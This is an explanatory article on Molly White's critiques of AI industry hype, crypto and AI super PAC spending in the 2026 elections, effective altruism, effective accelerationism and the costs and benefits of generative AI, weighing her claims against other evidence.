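# Molly White on AI industry hype, effective altruism and effective accelerationism

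## Molly White's work on crypto and the parallels she draws with AI

Molly White is an American software engineer, Wikipedia editor and writer, best known as a critic of the cryptocurrency industry. In her newsletter, Citation Needed, she also writes about how companies sell artificial intelligence, whether its benefits justify its drawbacks, and who funds its politics. She rejects both effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and effective accelerationism, whose followers want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible.

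White began editing Wikipedia at 13 and became one of its administrators while in high school. By early 2022 she had made more than 100,000 edits. She also served six years on the English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes between editors. Until May 2022 she worked as an engineer at HubSpot, a marketing-software company.

White took notice of crypto in 2021, when its promoters were pitching it as a technology for everyone. A blockchain is a shared ledger, kept by many computers, that lets parties who don't trust one another agree on a record. The computers add entries in batches, and each batch contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry invalidates every later batch. Doing without a central record-keeper duplicates work, since many machines store and check what one company's database could hold alone. Web3 was the proposal, promoted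 most heavily in 2021 and 2022, to rebuild online services on blockchains and crypto tokens.

In December 2021, White started Web3 Is Going Just Great, a website with a timeline of thefts, scams and collapsed projects. She later told the journalist Gil Duran, in The Nerd Reich's *A weapon of mass corruption*, that the mainstream press at the time was running "puff pieces" about overnight fortunes and that nobody seemed to be discussing the downside. A counter on the site adds up the losses, which had reached $12 billion by May 2023. In 2022, she proposed that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stop taking donations in cryptocurrency. Most of the editors who voted agreed with her, and the foundation stopped.

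### Hype

White extended the criticism to AI in March 2023, in an interview with The Austin Chronicle before her talk at South by Southwest. She described web3 as one of the technology industry's periodic hype bubbles. People with a stake in a technology present it as a magical invention that will change the world. Reporters, who in her view lean towards excitement about anything new, write headlines promising that crypto will replace the financial system or make ordinary people millionaires. A warning that the reader might lose everything may come at the end, but "people don't get that far", so the headline shapes what the public believes. When prices collapse, the industry moves on to the next big thing.

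Promoters can carry on without results because they can always promise them for later. In *The year of technoligarchy*, White recalled crypto enthusiasts swearing in 2021 that the "killer app" was just around the corner.

White also compared how the two technologies work, telling the Chronicle that, on inspection, a blockchain was "kind of just a database, except it's slower", and many AI tools were "just a large language model". A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, one fragment at a time. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The Chronicle's writer agreed that AI needed sceptics, but added that the problems of web3 "don't parallel exactly" with those of AI.

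How much does a shared sales pattern say about whether a technology works? On its own, very little. Sellers exaggerate good products as well as bad ones. Put as a rule of probability, seeing the hype should change a reader's odds like this:

odds after = odds before × P(hype if it works) ÷ P(hype if it does not)

If 80 percent of useful technologies and 90 percent of useless ones attracted this kind of promotion (the numbers are invented), the ratio would be 0.89. A reader who thought a technology was 50 percent likely to be useful should then lower that estimate to about 47 percent after seeing it promoted this way. Railways in the 1840s and websites in the 1990s both set off manias that ruined investors, but both technologies lasted.

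The pattern does matter for deciding whom to trust. If the praise starts with people who stand to profit, and reporters repeat it without checking, then a hundred enthusiastic articles add almost no evidence to the first press release. White therefore advised journalists to learn how the technology works, as opposed to how "people with vested interest" describe it, which is sound advice whatever they find.

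Her remark about how the technologies work is a weaker criticism of AI than of crypto. Calling a blockchain "just a slower database" is damaging because ordinary databases do most of the same jobs faster. No older and cheaper tool did what a language model does, and learning by predicting text doesn't obviously limit what a system can do. She also made the remark very early, at her festival talk on the day OpenAI released GPT-4. A year later, she wrote that AI tools are more broadly useful than blockchains.

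### Political money

White's second parallel, political spending, draws on financial records. In 2024 she built Follow the Crypto, a website that tracked the crypto industry's election spending. Much of that money went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. In June 2026 she expanded the site to cover AI and renamed it Tech Influence Watch. In *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, she put crypto's spending on the 2024 elections at more than $130 million and counted more than $400 million from the two industries together for the 2026 cycle.

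The first total is the money that crypto super PACs spent on races. The second is everything the companies and their executives had contributed, spent or not, including $85.2 million from Elon Musk and $83.8 million from the investor Jeff Yass, two large Republican donors with many interests besides crypto and AI. White's subheading, which described the companies as spending the $400 million "to buy Congress", therefore goes further than her data. In *Tech Influence Watch*, White reported that contributions had reached $526.6 million by October. She warned that contributions, PAC funds and election spending are the same money at three stages and can't be added together to get a larger total.

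For comparison with the $130 million, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs had spent about $250 million by election day.

| Super PAC spending, 2026 cycle | Crypto | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $170.5 million | $79 million |
| House and Senate seats | 100 | 68 |
| To help Republicans | $125.5 million | $28.8 million |
| To help Democrats | $45 million | $50.2 million |

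White argues that AI companies are following crypto's playbook, and she starts with the people involved in both industries' political spending. Josh Vlasto, a longtime adviser to Fairshake, the super PAC network behind most of crypto's 2024 spending, now leads Leading the Future, the largest AI network. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive who sits on the board of the crypto exchange Coinbase and helped set up Fairshake, is also one of the people behind Leading the Future. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funds both networks. When White launched her site, she had found 15 races in which both industries were active, with combined spending of $26.5 million. In seven of those races, the Republican arms of Fairshake and Leading the Future had both spent money to support the same candidate. In Illinois' 2nd District, the AI network supported one candidate while the crypto network attacked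 an opponent, which helped the same candidate but made the combined effort harder to see. She concluded that the PACs are "increasingly the same operation with aligned goals", namely deregulation and weaker consumer protection.

The two industries' election tactics also match. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* observed that crypto's election ads do not try to persuade anyone that crypto is important. The Texas Tribune (2026) found the same approach in an AI-funded ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The Republican arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 showing the ad before the March primary. The ad called Gober a "MAGA warrior", praised technology investment as a way to "defeat China" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober won the nomination.

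White has good evidence that Fairshake and Leading the Future share management. The overlap in the races they enter is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees with the same funder and advisers would tend to choose the same candidates even if they never discussed them. None of her evidence covers the other AI network, Public First, which exists to oppose Leading the Future.

### New York's 12th district

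The two AI networks took opposite sides in a Democratic primary in Manhattan on June 23, 2026. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, was running for Jerry Nadler's House seat. When White launched her site, Leading the Future's Democratic arm had spent $6.3 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm had spent about $3.5 million for him. White attributed the money against Bores to Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, and the money for him to Anthropic, which makes Claude.

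The largest donors to Leading the Future were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) described the groups supporting Bores as partly funded by Anthropic. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First. The company is linked to the Bores campaign, but more loosely than White's wording suggests.

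White's figures also date from early in the race, when spending totals were misleading. Sataua reports that by the end, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First had spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal records, puts the two networks' combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million to help Bores, so crypto money was not all on one side either. Outside groups spent over $40 million in total, making this the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

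Bores finished second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so Leading the Future kept one of the law's authors out of Congress, but one of its sponsors won the seat. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. He may be right, but about $15 million of advertising in Bores' favour would also have helped him, and the result doesn't show how much of his support came from each.

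In the table above, both networks' spending on Bores counts as money on the Democratic side because it went into a Democratic primary. Without that roughly $23 million, AI money splits almost evenly between the parties, while crypto money still favours Republicans by nearly three to one.

### Interested parties and safety rules

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future promised at its launch to oppose "policies that stifle innovation". By the time of the Bores race, it was telling reporters that it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. After the primary, Vlasto told Axios that the group would keep backing candidates who favour a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". A single national framework would override state laws such as the RAISE Act. Public First wants stronger safeguards and objects to blocking the states in the meantime. When Anthropic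 announced a $20 million gift to a nonprofit linked to Public First in February 2026, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

White is skeptical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. She summarizes OpenAI's position as "don't regulate us". Anthropic presents its policies, and by extension its product, as the responsible alternative, but she thinks such efforts often serve to hamper competitors under the claim of protecting the public. She writes that the dispute looks from outside like a tug-of-war between rival firms.

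Her suspicion is reasonable, but it cannot settle whether a given rule is good. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this general problem "bootleggers and Baptists", because Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons and bootleggers profited from the same bans. The bootleggers' profits are a reason to ignore their testimony about the law, but whether the law does any good depends on how it affects drinking. Judging an AI safety rule likewise means asking what it requires, whom it covers and whether it would reduce harm. The RAISE Act applies to the largest developers, including Anthropic, and spares small ones, which counts against the idea that it is meant to shut out newcomers. It could still favour Anthropic if the company already does most of what the law requires and its rivals do not. White names no provision in her essay that works this way, so her charge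 remains a hypothesis about motive. The same reasoning applies to Leading the Future. Its donors would profit from a single national standard, but that standard might still be the better policy.

### Whether the playbook works for AI

The day before the New York primary, the journalist Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the imitation of crypto's political strategy had already failed. Fairshake ran ads against any candidate who opposed crypto, which worked, in her account, because most voters pay no attention to crypto. A politician who crossed the industry faced millions of dollars in attack ads and gained no votes for doing so, so others learned to keep quiet. Piper called Leading the Future a bet by AI's own builders against the importance of AI. Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI, she argued, so an attack from AI investors can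 give voters a reason to support a candidate.

White had argued that political spending by both industries can become a liability once voters know where it comes from, which is the reason she gives for running the site. She drew this lesson from the Illinois primaries, where two Democrats, Juliana Stratton and La Shawn Ford, called out the crypto money spent against them and won. Piper's explanation depends instead on how much voters care about the subject.

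Both industries did badly in the November elections. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that their favoured candidates had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the following morning. Crypto's largest bet, $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate for Ohio, failed. So did AI's largest bet on a contested general election, $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". A Fairshake spokesman nevertheless claimed victory in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, broke that figure down and found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

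Piper's theory fits the AI results well. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. The theory fits Ohio less well, since crypto was supposedly the safe subject and the industry spent more there than it ever had on a single race. White reads the November results as answering whether voters were turning against heavy tech spending, which Illinois had left open. Her own list supplies a simpler explanation. In all nine losses a Democrat beat a Republican, in a year when Democrats took Senate seats in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, and most of those Republicans might have lost even if neither industry had spent anything.

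The same caution applies to White and Piper's view that Brown's 2024 defeat in Ohio proves $40 million of crypto money worked, since he lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by eleven. Fairshake certainly gained a reputation, and White argues that much of its leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of it. Leading the Future never gained a similar reputation. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

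## Her case against effective altruism and effective accelerationism

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and took him back five days later. Many commentators explained the dispute as a fight between effective altruism and effective accelerationism. White rejected both movements that month in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, arguing that they offered a thin philosophical justification for what Silicon Valley wanted to do anyway.

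### What the two movements believe

Effective altruists aim, in their website's words, to "find the best ways to help others". They start from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1971 argument that if a person can save a child's life with little sacrifice, it makes no moral difference whether the child is nearby or on the other side of the world. Two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, turned this into a programme for giving around 2010. The philosopher Alice Crary describes the programme in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021) as an application of consequentialism, the theory that an act is right or wrong because of its results.

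To compare results in a common unit, effective altruists often use the quality-adjusted life year, which is one year of life in full health. A treatment that gives ten people five more years each, at 80 percent of full health, produces 10 × 5 × 0.8 = 40 of these units. Dividing the treatment's cost by 40 gives a cost per unit, which can be compared with that of other treatments. White thinks this squeezes "messy, squishy" human problems into equations.

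Longtermism extends the comparison to people not yet born. P2P Foundation's *Effective Altruism* quotes MacAskill's definition of it as the view that improving the far future is "a key moral priority of our time". If far more people will live in the future than are alive now, a small improvement in their prospects can outweigh a large improvement for people today. This reasoning led many effective altruists to focus on AI, because they fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, could end human life.

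White misdescribes that fear in two ways. She defines AGI as "a truly sentient, hyperintelligent artificial being", but AGI could match people at every cognitive task without feeling anything or being far more intelligent than they are. She also writes that these people think AGI is inevitable. Some do, but The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom it counts among the movement's leaders, called for global limits on AI development, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres. He would not have proposed this if he thought AGI was inevitable.

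Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, arose partly as a backlash. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by the pseudonymous writers Jezos and bayeslord (2022), derives the movement's aims from physics. They begin with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and use more of it. They see both life and growing economies as results of this process. They conclude that people should speed it up and follow the "will of the universe" (quoted in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*) towards a "technocapital singularity".

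White says that this only sounds scientific. The theorem that the founders cite is real, however. In one form it compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) ÷ P(backwards) = e^(entropy produced ÷ k)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant. The more energy a process scatters as heat, the less likely it is to reverse. White is too harsh on this physics, but it doesn't follow from it that whatever spreads is good, since a forest fire also spreads and scatters a great deal of energy.

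The best-known sympathizer is Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whose firm later paid for much of the AI industry's election advertising. In October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which describes a "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation that spirals upward forever (Fortune, 2023).

### Justifying almost anything

White's broadest charge is that followers of either doctrine can use it to justify nearly anything. She begins with earning to give, the practice of taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. A graduate who joins a charity mostly displaces another applicant who would have done the job almost as well, whereas one who becomes a trader and donates $100,000 a year gives the charity money it would otherwise lack. That is enough to save about 20 lives at the $5,000 or so per life that effective altruists often quote for the best charities.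 White points out that the same reasoning can excuse working for an arms manufacturer, or even hiring a housekeeper, since the time spent cleaning could be spent earning.

The movement's careers advisers at 80,000 Hours tell readers to avoid seriously harmful jobs even when the donations seem to outweigh the damage. MacAskill wrote in 2015 that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. White was therefore describing an older version of the movement when she called the idea widely held, but she is right that its advocates had students at elite universities in mind.

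Her next example is MacAskill's advice against boycotting sweatshops, in which he wrote that "there is no question" that they benefit people in poor countries. He reasoned that the workers' alternatives, such as farm labour or scavenging, are usually worse, so a boycott takes away their best option. But the economists Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon found otherwise in *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health* (2018). They studied nearly a thousand applicants for factory jobs in Ethiopia and chose at random who received an offer. The jobs paid no better than the alternatives and caused more serious health problems, and most of those who took them left within months. MacAskill was too confident, but an experiment could test his claim, whereas a doctrine that permits everything is hard to test.

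White's charge fits Andreessen's manifesto better. He wrote that slowing AI at all will lead to deaths, and that it is "a form of murder" when people die whom AI could have saved if its development had not been prevented. Fortune (2023) objected that hardly anyone wants to slow AI in medicine, and asked about the people AI might kill.

A made-up example shows how much depends on that question. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, so a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 1,000,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000, or about 0.012 percentage points. Nobody can measure that chance nearly so precisely. No observation will therefore correct an accelerationist who assumes that the delay achieves less and calls it murder, or a longtermist who assumes that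 it achieves more and calls haste reckless.

White's charge is strong against e/acc and against longtermist arguments that rest on tiny probabilities, but weak against effective altruist funding for mosquito nets, because researchers can test in trials whether nets save lives. The misuse of a principle also doesn't refute it, since people have used rules and scripture to excuse cruelty too.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

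White writes that someone could use effective altruism to justify a massive fraud, as long as he planned to give the money away someday. She adds, "You know, hypothetically," referring to Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who founded the crypto exchange FTX. In *A preview of the Sam Bankman-Fried trial*, White explains that FTX let its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, draw on customers' deposits with effectively no limit. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was gone.

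A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later. The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to pay $11 billion, as White reported in *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*. He lost his appeal in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

Whether or not effective altruism caused the fraud, it certainly shaped Bankman-Fried's career, since MacAskill had encouraged him as a student to earn to give. It may also have shaped his attitude to risk. Most people value a second million less than the first, which makes them cautious, but a second million buys about as many mosquito nets as the first, so a donor has a reason to accept bigger gambles. Bankman-Fried took this reasoning a long way. In *The FTX trial, day five*, White recalls his saying that he would flip a coin that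 destroyed the world on tails, provided that heads made the world more than twice as good. If heads multiplied the world's value by 2.1, one flip would have an expected value of 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05 worlds, compared with 1 for not playing. Ten flips in a row would have an expected value of about 1.6 worlds but leave a 1 in 1,024 chance that any world remained.

The most direct testimony came from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Bankman-Fried. InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie,’* quotes her telling the jury that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules against lying and stealing did not hold up under that theory. She thought this had, over time, made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal". Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, but she was describing her own conduct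 as well as his. White's report on that day's testimony, *The FTX trial, day six*, covers the seven versions of Alameda's accounts that Ellison prepared to mislead lenders. It leaves out her testimony about utilitarianism, which is the best evidence for the argument White made a month later.

White preferred to cite a private exchange from days after the collapse, in which the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. "Yeah," he answered, then added, "I mean that's not *all* of it. but it's a lot." In *Michael Lewis's Going Infinite*, White criticized Bankman-Fried's biographer for leaving this conversation out. But to the extent that his ethics was a front, it can't explain why he stole. Ellison's testimony suggests that a utilitarian outlook weakened some of the group's scruples. It doesn't show that he would have been honest without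 that outlook, since many people have misused customers' money without being guided by any philosophy.

Effective altruism's leaders did not excuse Bankman-Fried. MacAskill immediately said that anyone who had deceived customers had abandoned the movement's principles, and the team running the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's longtermist charity, resigned. In a book published a few months before the collapse, MacAskill had also written that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would bring about the best outcome. A critic can reply that a strict consequentialist has no firm reason to agree. White reported that the prosecutor made a similar point at sentencing, warning that Bankman-Fried "would do it again" if he believed the calculation favoured it.

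His lawyers used some of the same reasoning. They wanted to tell the jury that Alameda's $500 million stake in Anthropic had soared in value. An accounting professor testified that at least $384 million of the money invested must have come from FTX's customers, as White reported in *The FTX trial, day eleven*. The judge kept the lawyers' argument out of the trial, and at sentencing he said that a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins does not deserve a lighter sentence for paying it back.

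White's strongest point is that Bankman-Fried enjoyed the reputation of a philanthropist. He cultivated it. Ellison testified that he had swapped a luxury company car for a Toyota Corolla because it was "better for his image", while he lived in a Bahamian penthouse. MacAskill advised the Future Fund, and 80,000 Hours held Bankman-Fried up as an example. Charlotte Alter reported in Time in 2023 that former colleagues had been warning the movement's leaders about his honesty since 2018. Those leaders could have made him look more trustworthy than he was without knowing of any fraud.

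White also writes that Bankman-Fried never seemed to donate much of his wealth. The Future Fund had committed about $160 million by September 2022, some of which it never paid. That is a large sum for a charity's first year, but only about 0.6 percent of his peak paper wealth of $26 billion. The charity behind several of the movement's main organizations also agreed to return about $27 million of the money to the bankrupt company.

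### Whose interests the doctrines serve

White finds it suspicious that philosophies from Silicon Valley "all happen to align with their adherents becoming disgustingly wealthy". She concedes that some effective altruists give away a substantial share of their earnings and live modestly. This group is larger than she implies, since about 10,000 people have pledged at least a tenth of their income to charity. The movement's largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have given away billions of dollars from the fortune Moskovitz made at Facebook before he took up effective altruism.

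Her best example on the other side is Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that an effective altruist charity bought for about £15 million to host conferences. White converts this to $19 million, which would have saved about 3,800 people if spent on bed nets at $5,000 a life. The house was a strange purchase for people who recommend bed nets, but her comparison greatly overstates its cost. The buyers answered that they had not used the money up, because they could resell the house, and they put it on the market in 2024. The real cost was therefore the upkeep, any loss on the sale and whatever good the money could have done in the meantime.

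Andreessen has a more obvious interest, as his firm invests in AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), he and Horowitz defended the manifesto by arguing that technology improves the quality of life and can support marginalized communities. A few months earlier, in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen had himself accused the large AI companies of self-interest, arguing that they want regulation because it would protect them from start-ups. White later voiced much the same suspicion about Anthropic.

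As with AI safety rules, the backers' motives don't determine whether they are right, but motives matter more when nobody can check the claim. Guesses about the chance of extinction deserve much less weight when they come from investors or from people whose salaries depend on preventing it.

### Distraction from present harms

According to White, both movements assume that AGI is "just around the corner". She argues that talk of extinction or miracle cures draws attention away from people AI is hurting now, such as artists and badly paid data workers, and that this is "incredibly convenient" for those who profit from AI. The editors of Nature had made a similar complaint in June 2023. The philosopher Huw Price answered them in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which it deserves serious attention.

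*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries. The experiments were run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, people rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. The third, with 4,800 Americans, was the only one to include all three ratings.

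The extinction stories worked as intended, raising people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If White were right, the same stories should have lowered concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction stories | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
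| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A small P value means that chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference, and the adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Only one result supports White's view. In May, readers of the extinction stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with a P value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect disappeared in a larger sample in June. The June participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes.

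These experiments measured opinions after a few minutes of reading. Extinction could still displace other subjects in legislative hearings and newspapers, where time and space are limited. Hoes and Gilardi also tested only the fear of disaster as a distraction, and White thinks promises of miracle cures distract people too. But she wrote that it's "easy to distract people", and the people in these experiments were not distracted. Extinction also doesn't seem to hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that campaigns built on it have not produced lasting mobilization, while concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

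White also treated the nearness of AGI as something the two movements took for granted, and in late 2023 she had reason to. That autumn, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That was more than two decades away, although a survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. By December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. Some leaders of the main laboratories now expect AGI within two or three years. They have an interest in saying so and may be wrong, but the belief that AGI is near no longer depends on either movement.

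### More than two sides

White closes her essay by warning against treating the AI debate as a contest between effective altruists and accelerationists. Altman's firing from OpenAI supports her. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because it no longer trusted him, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The New Atlantis, by contrast, repeats the report that board members were driven by effective altruism and fired him because they doubted his commitment to safety.

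She would rather listen to Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna, Margaret Mitchell and Emily M. Bender. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team until the company forced them out. Hanna works with Gebru at an independent research institute, and Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Bender, Gebru and Mitchell co-wrote a 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", which warned about the costs and biases of large language models nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared.

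In a footnote, White says that the "vast majority" of people who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists. She gives no figures, but this is very likely true, and it weakens her account of who fears a catastrophe. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company chiefs signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had helped to invent the technology and came to that fear through their own field, so rejecting effective altruism does not address their concerns.

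## Whether generative AI is worth its costs

In April 2024, five months after rejecting both movements, White published *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* In it, she asked whether generative AI does enough good to excuse the present harms she had accused the movements of obscuring. Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or video after training on large amounts of existing work.

White argues that the benefits of generative AI don't justify its harm. She thinks the tools help with some tasks but fall far short of what their makers promise, and that much of what they do well may not need doing. She also thinks they do huge harm to workers, the environment and the public.

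White thinks critics should first concede that generative AI has some uses. Someone who has saved an hour with ChatGPT and then reads that AI is useless will think "wait, that's not been my experience at all" and may ignore the rest of the criticism. She nearly dismissed it as useless herself after a few poor results in early tests. In a November 2026 podcast, Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, made the kind of claim she warns against: "The costs are too high. The benefits are not real." He was quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models.

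White says her feelings about AI resemble her feelings about blockchains, which she doesn't consider useless either. Most people who adopted a blockchain could have used a trusted record-keeper instead, so they got the flaws without the benefits. She doesn't much want the uses that do suit a blockchain, such as gambling on token prices. She finds AI "more broadly useful", with "similarly monstrous costs".

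The comparison works less well for the technologies' weaknesses. The duplicated work that slows a blockchain down can't be removed, because it is part of what makes it a blockchain, but no similar constraint prevented language models from improving on what they could do in 2024.

### Her trials

White based much of the essay on her own use of the tools. She gave Claude an issue of her newsletter to proofread, and it flagged eight possible errors. By her count, four were real mistakes, and a fifth was an error inside a quotation. The other three were little help. In one, Claude mistook the correct year, 2024, for a typo and suggested 2023.

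White concluded that she didn't need generative AI for proofreading, since ordinary software does it well and doesn't invent errors. But Claude caught four errors, including one a spellchecker would have missed, where the newsletter announced 11 new entries on her crypto website but listed only seven.

The tools impressed her more at coding. ChatGPT wrote a script to convert a list of blogs from one file format to another, and it ran without other changes once she filled in the file's location. Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, did worse when she was writing a browser extension. It set up the project in an outdated format and kept suggesting code that looked plausible but didn't work, and she eventually turned it off.

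She tested the prose of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with prompts of varying detail. The results reminded her of the sugary "waitress voice" she and her colleagues used to put on for customers. She wrote that anyone who has spotted obvious machine text "immediately knows the difference". That may be true of obvious cases, but readers can't know how much machine text they have failed to notice.

She tried again in mid-2024 with GPT-4o, using the draft of a talk, and described the results in a post among her *Thoughts tagged "artificial intelligence"*. The model's rewrite was bland. When she asked whether the talk was in the right order, it gave her an outline that helped her see the structure she already had. It also listed reasons for and against cutting a passage, which she decided to keep. She called language models "terrible writers, but decent editorial rubber ducks", after the programmers'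 habit of explaining a problem to a rubber duck to understand it. One flaw was that the models she had used never criticized her harshly.

Other people who write as part of their jobs still divide the labour this way. In *How I Use LLMs Aug 2026*, Wood (2026) says agents do about 99 percent of his coding, but he writes prose himself because writing helps him think and shows colleagues that he made an effort. Mike Masnick of Techdirt built his own AI editing tool but still writes his own articles. White doesn't use AI to generate her newsletter's text or images, except as labelled examples.

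### What has changed since 2024

White's most detailed assessment of the tools is from 2024, and parts of it are out of date. She wrote that Copilot was "not going to architect a project for you". When she tried a request from a Microsoft advertisement, to write the code for a 3D open-world game, Copilot's reply was an apology and a short script that moves an object.

In August 2026, Willison had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, build a game about a raccoon. It took 52 minutes and would have cost $23.28 at full prices. Codex reviewed screenshots but missed an enormous black sphere over the raccoon's head, which it fixed when Willison pointed it out. By November, he was calling October an inflection point for making games this way. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy dates the wider change to the previous winter. In a post Willison quoted, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work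 before December and basically work since".

White also wrote that language models can't produce novel ideas, because a system built to generate plausible approximations of its training data can offer at best "some mashup of other peoples' thinking". That reasoning would apply to later models too. By late 2026, however, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and it can't have copied the solutions from its training data because nobody had found them before.

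Even if these solutions are mashups of known techniques, as a defender of White could argue, so are many proofs by human mathematicians. White anticipates this reply in a footnote, but she calls it insulting to human ingenuity rather than answering it.

Her warning about fabrication has held up better. She would not trust language models with "anything of real import", because a reader has to check everything for errors. In July 2026, Moody reported in Techdirt that a Munich court had barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers through the AI summaries above its search results. The summaries had tied the publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies, and none of the linked sources made that connection.

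### How large the gains are

White thought AI offered "perhaps small increases in productivity", and only to people who fully understood its limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But developers told to double a count can split one change into two. In June 2026, Masnick made a related complaint about companies that rank employees by how much AI they use, since employees can easily raise their totals with useless work.

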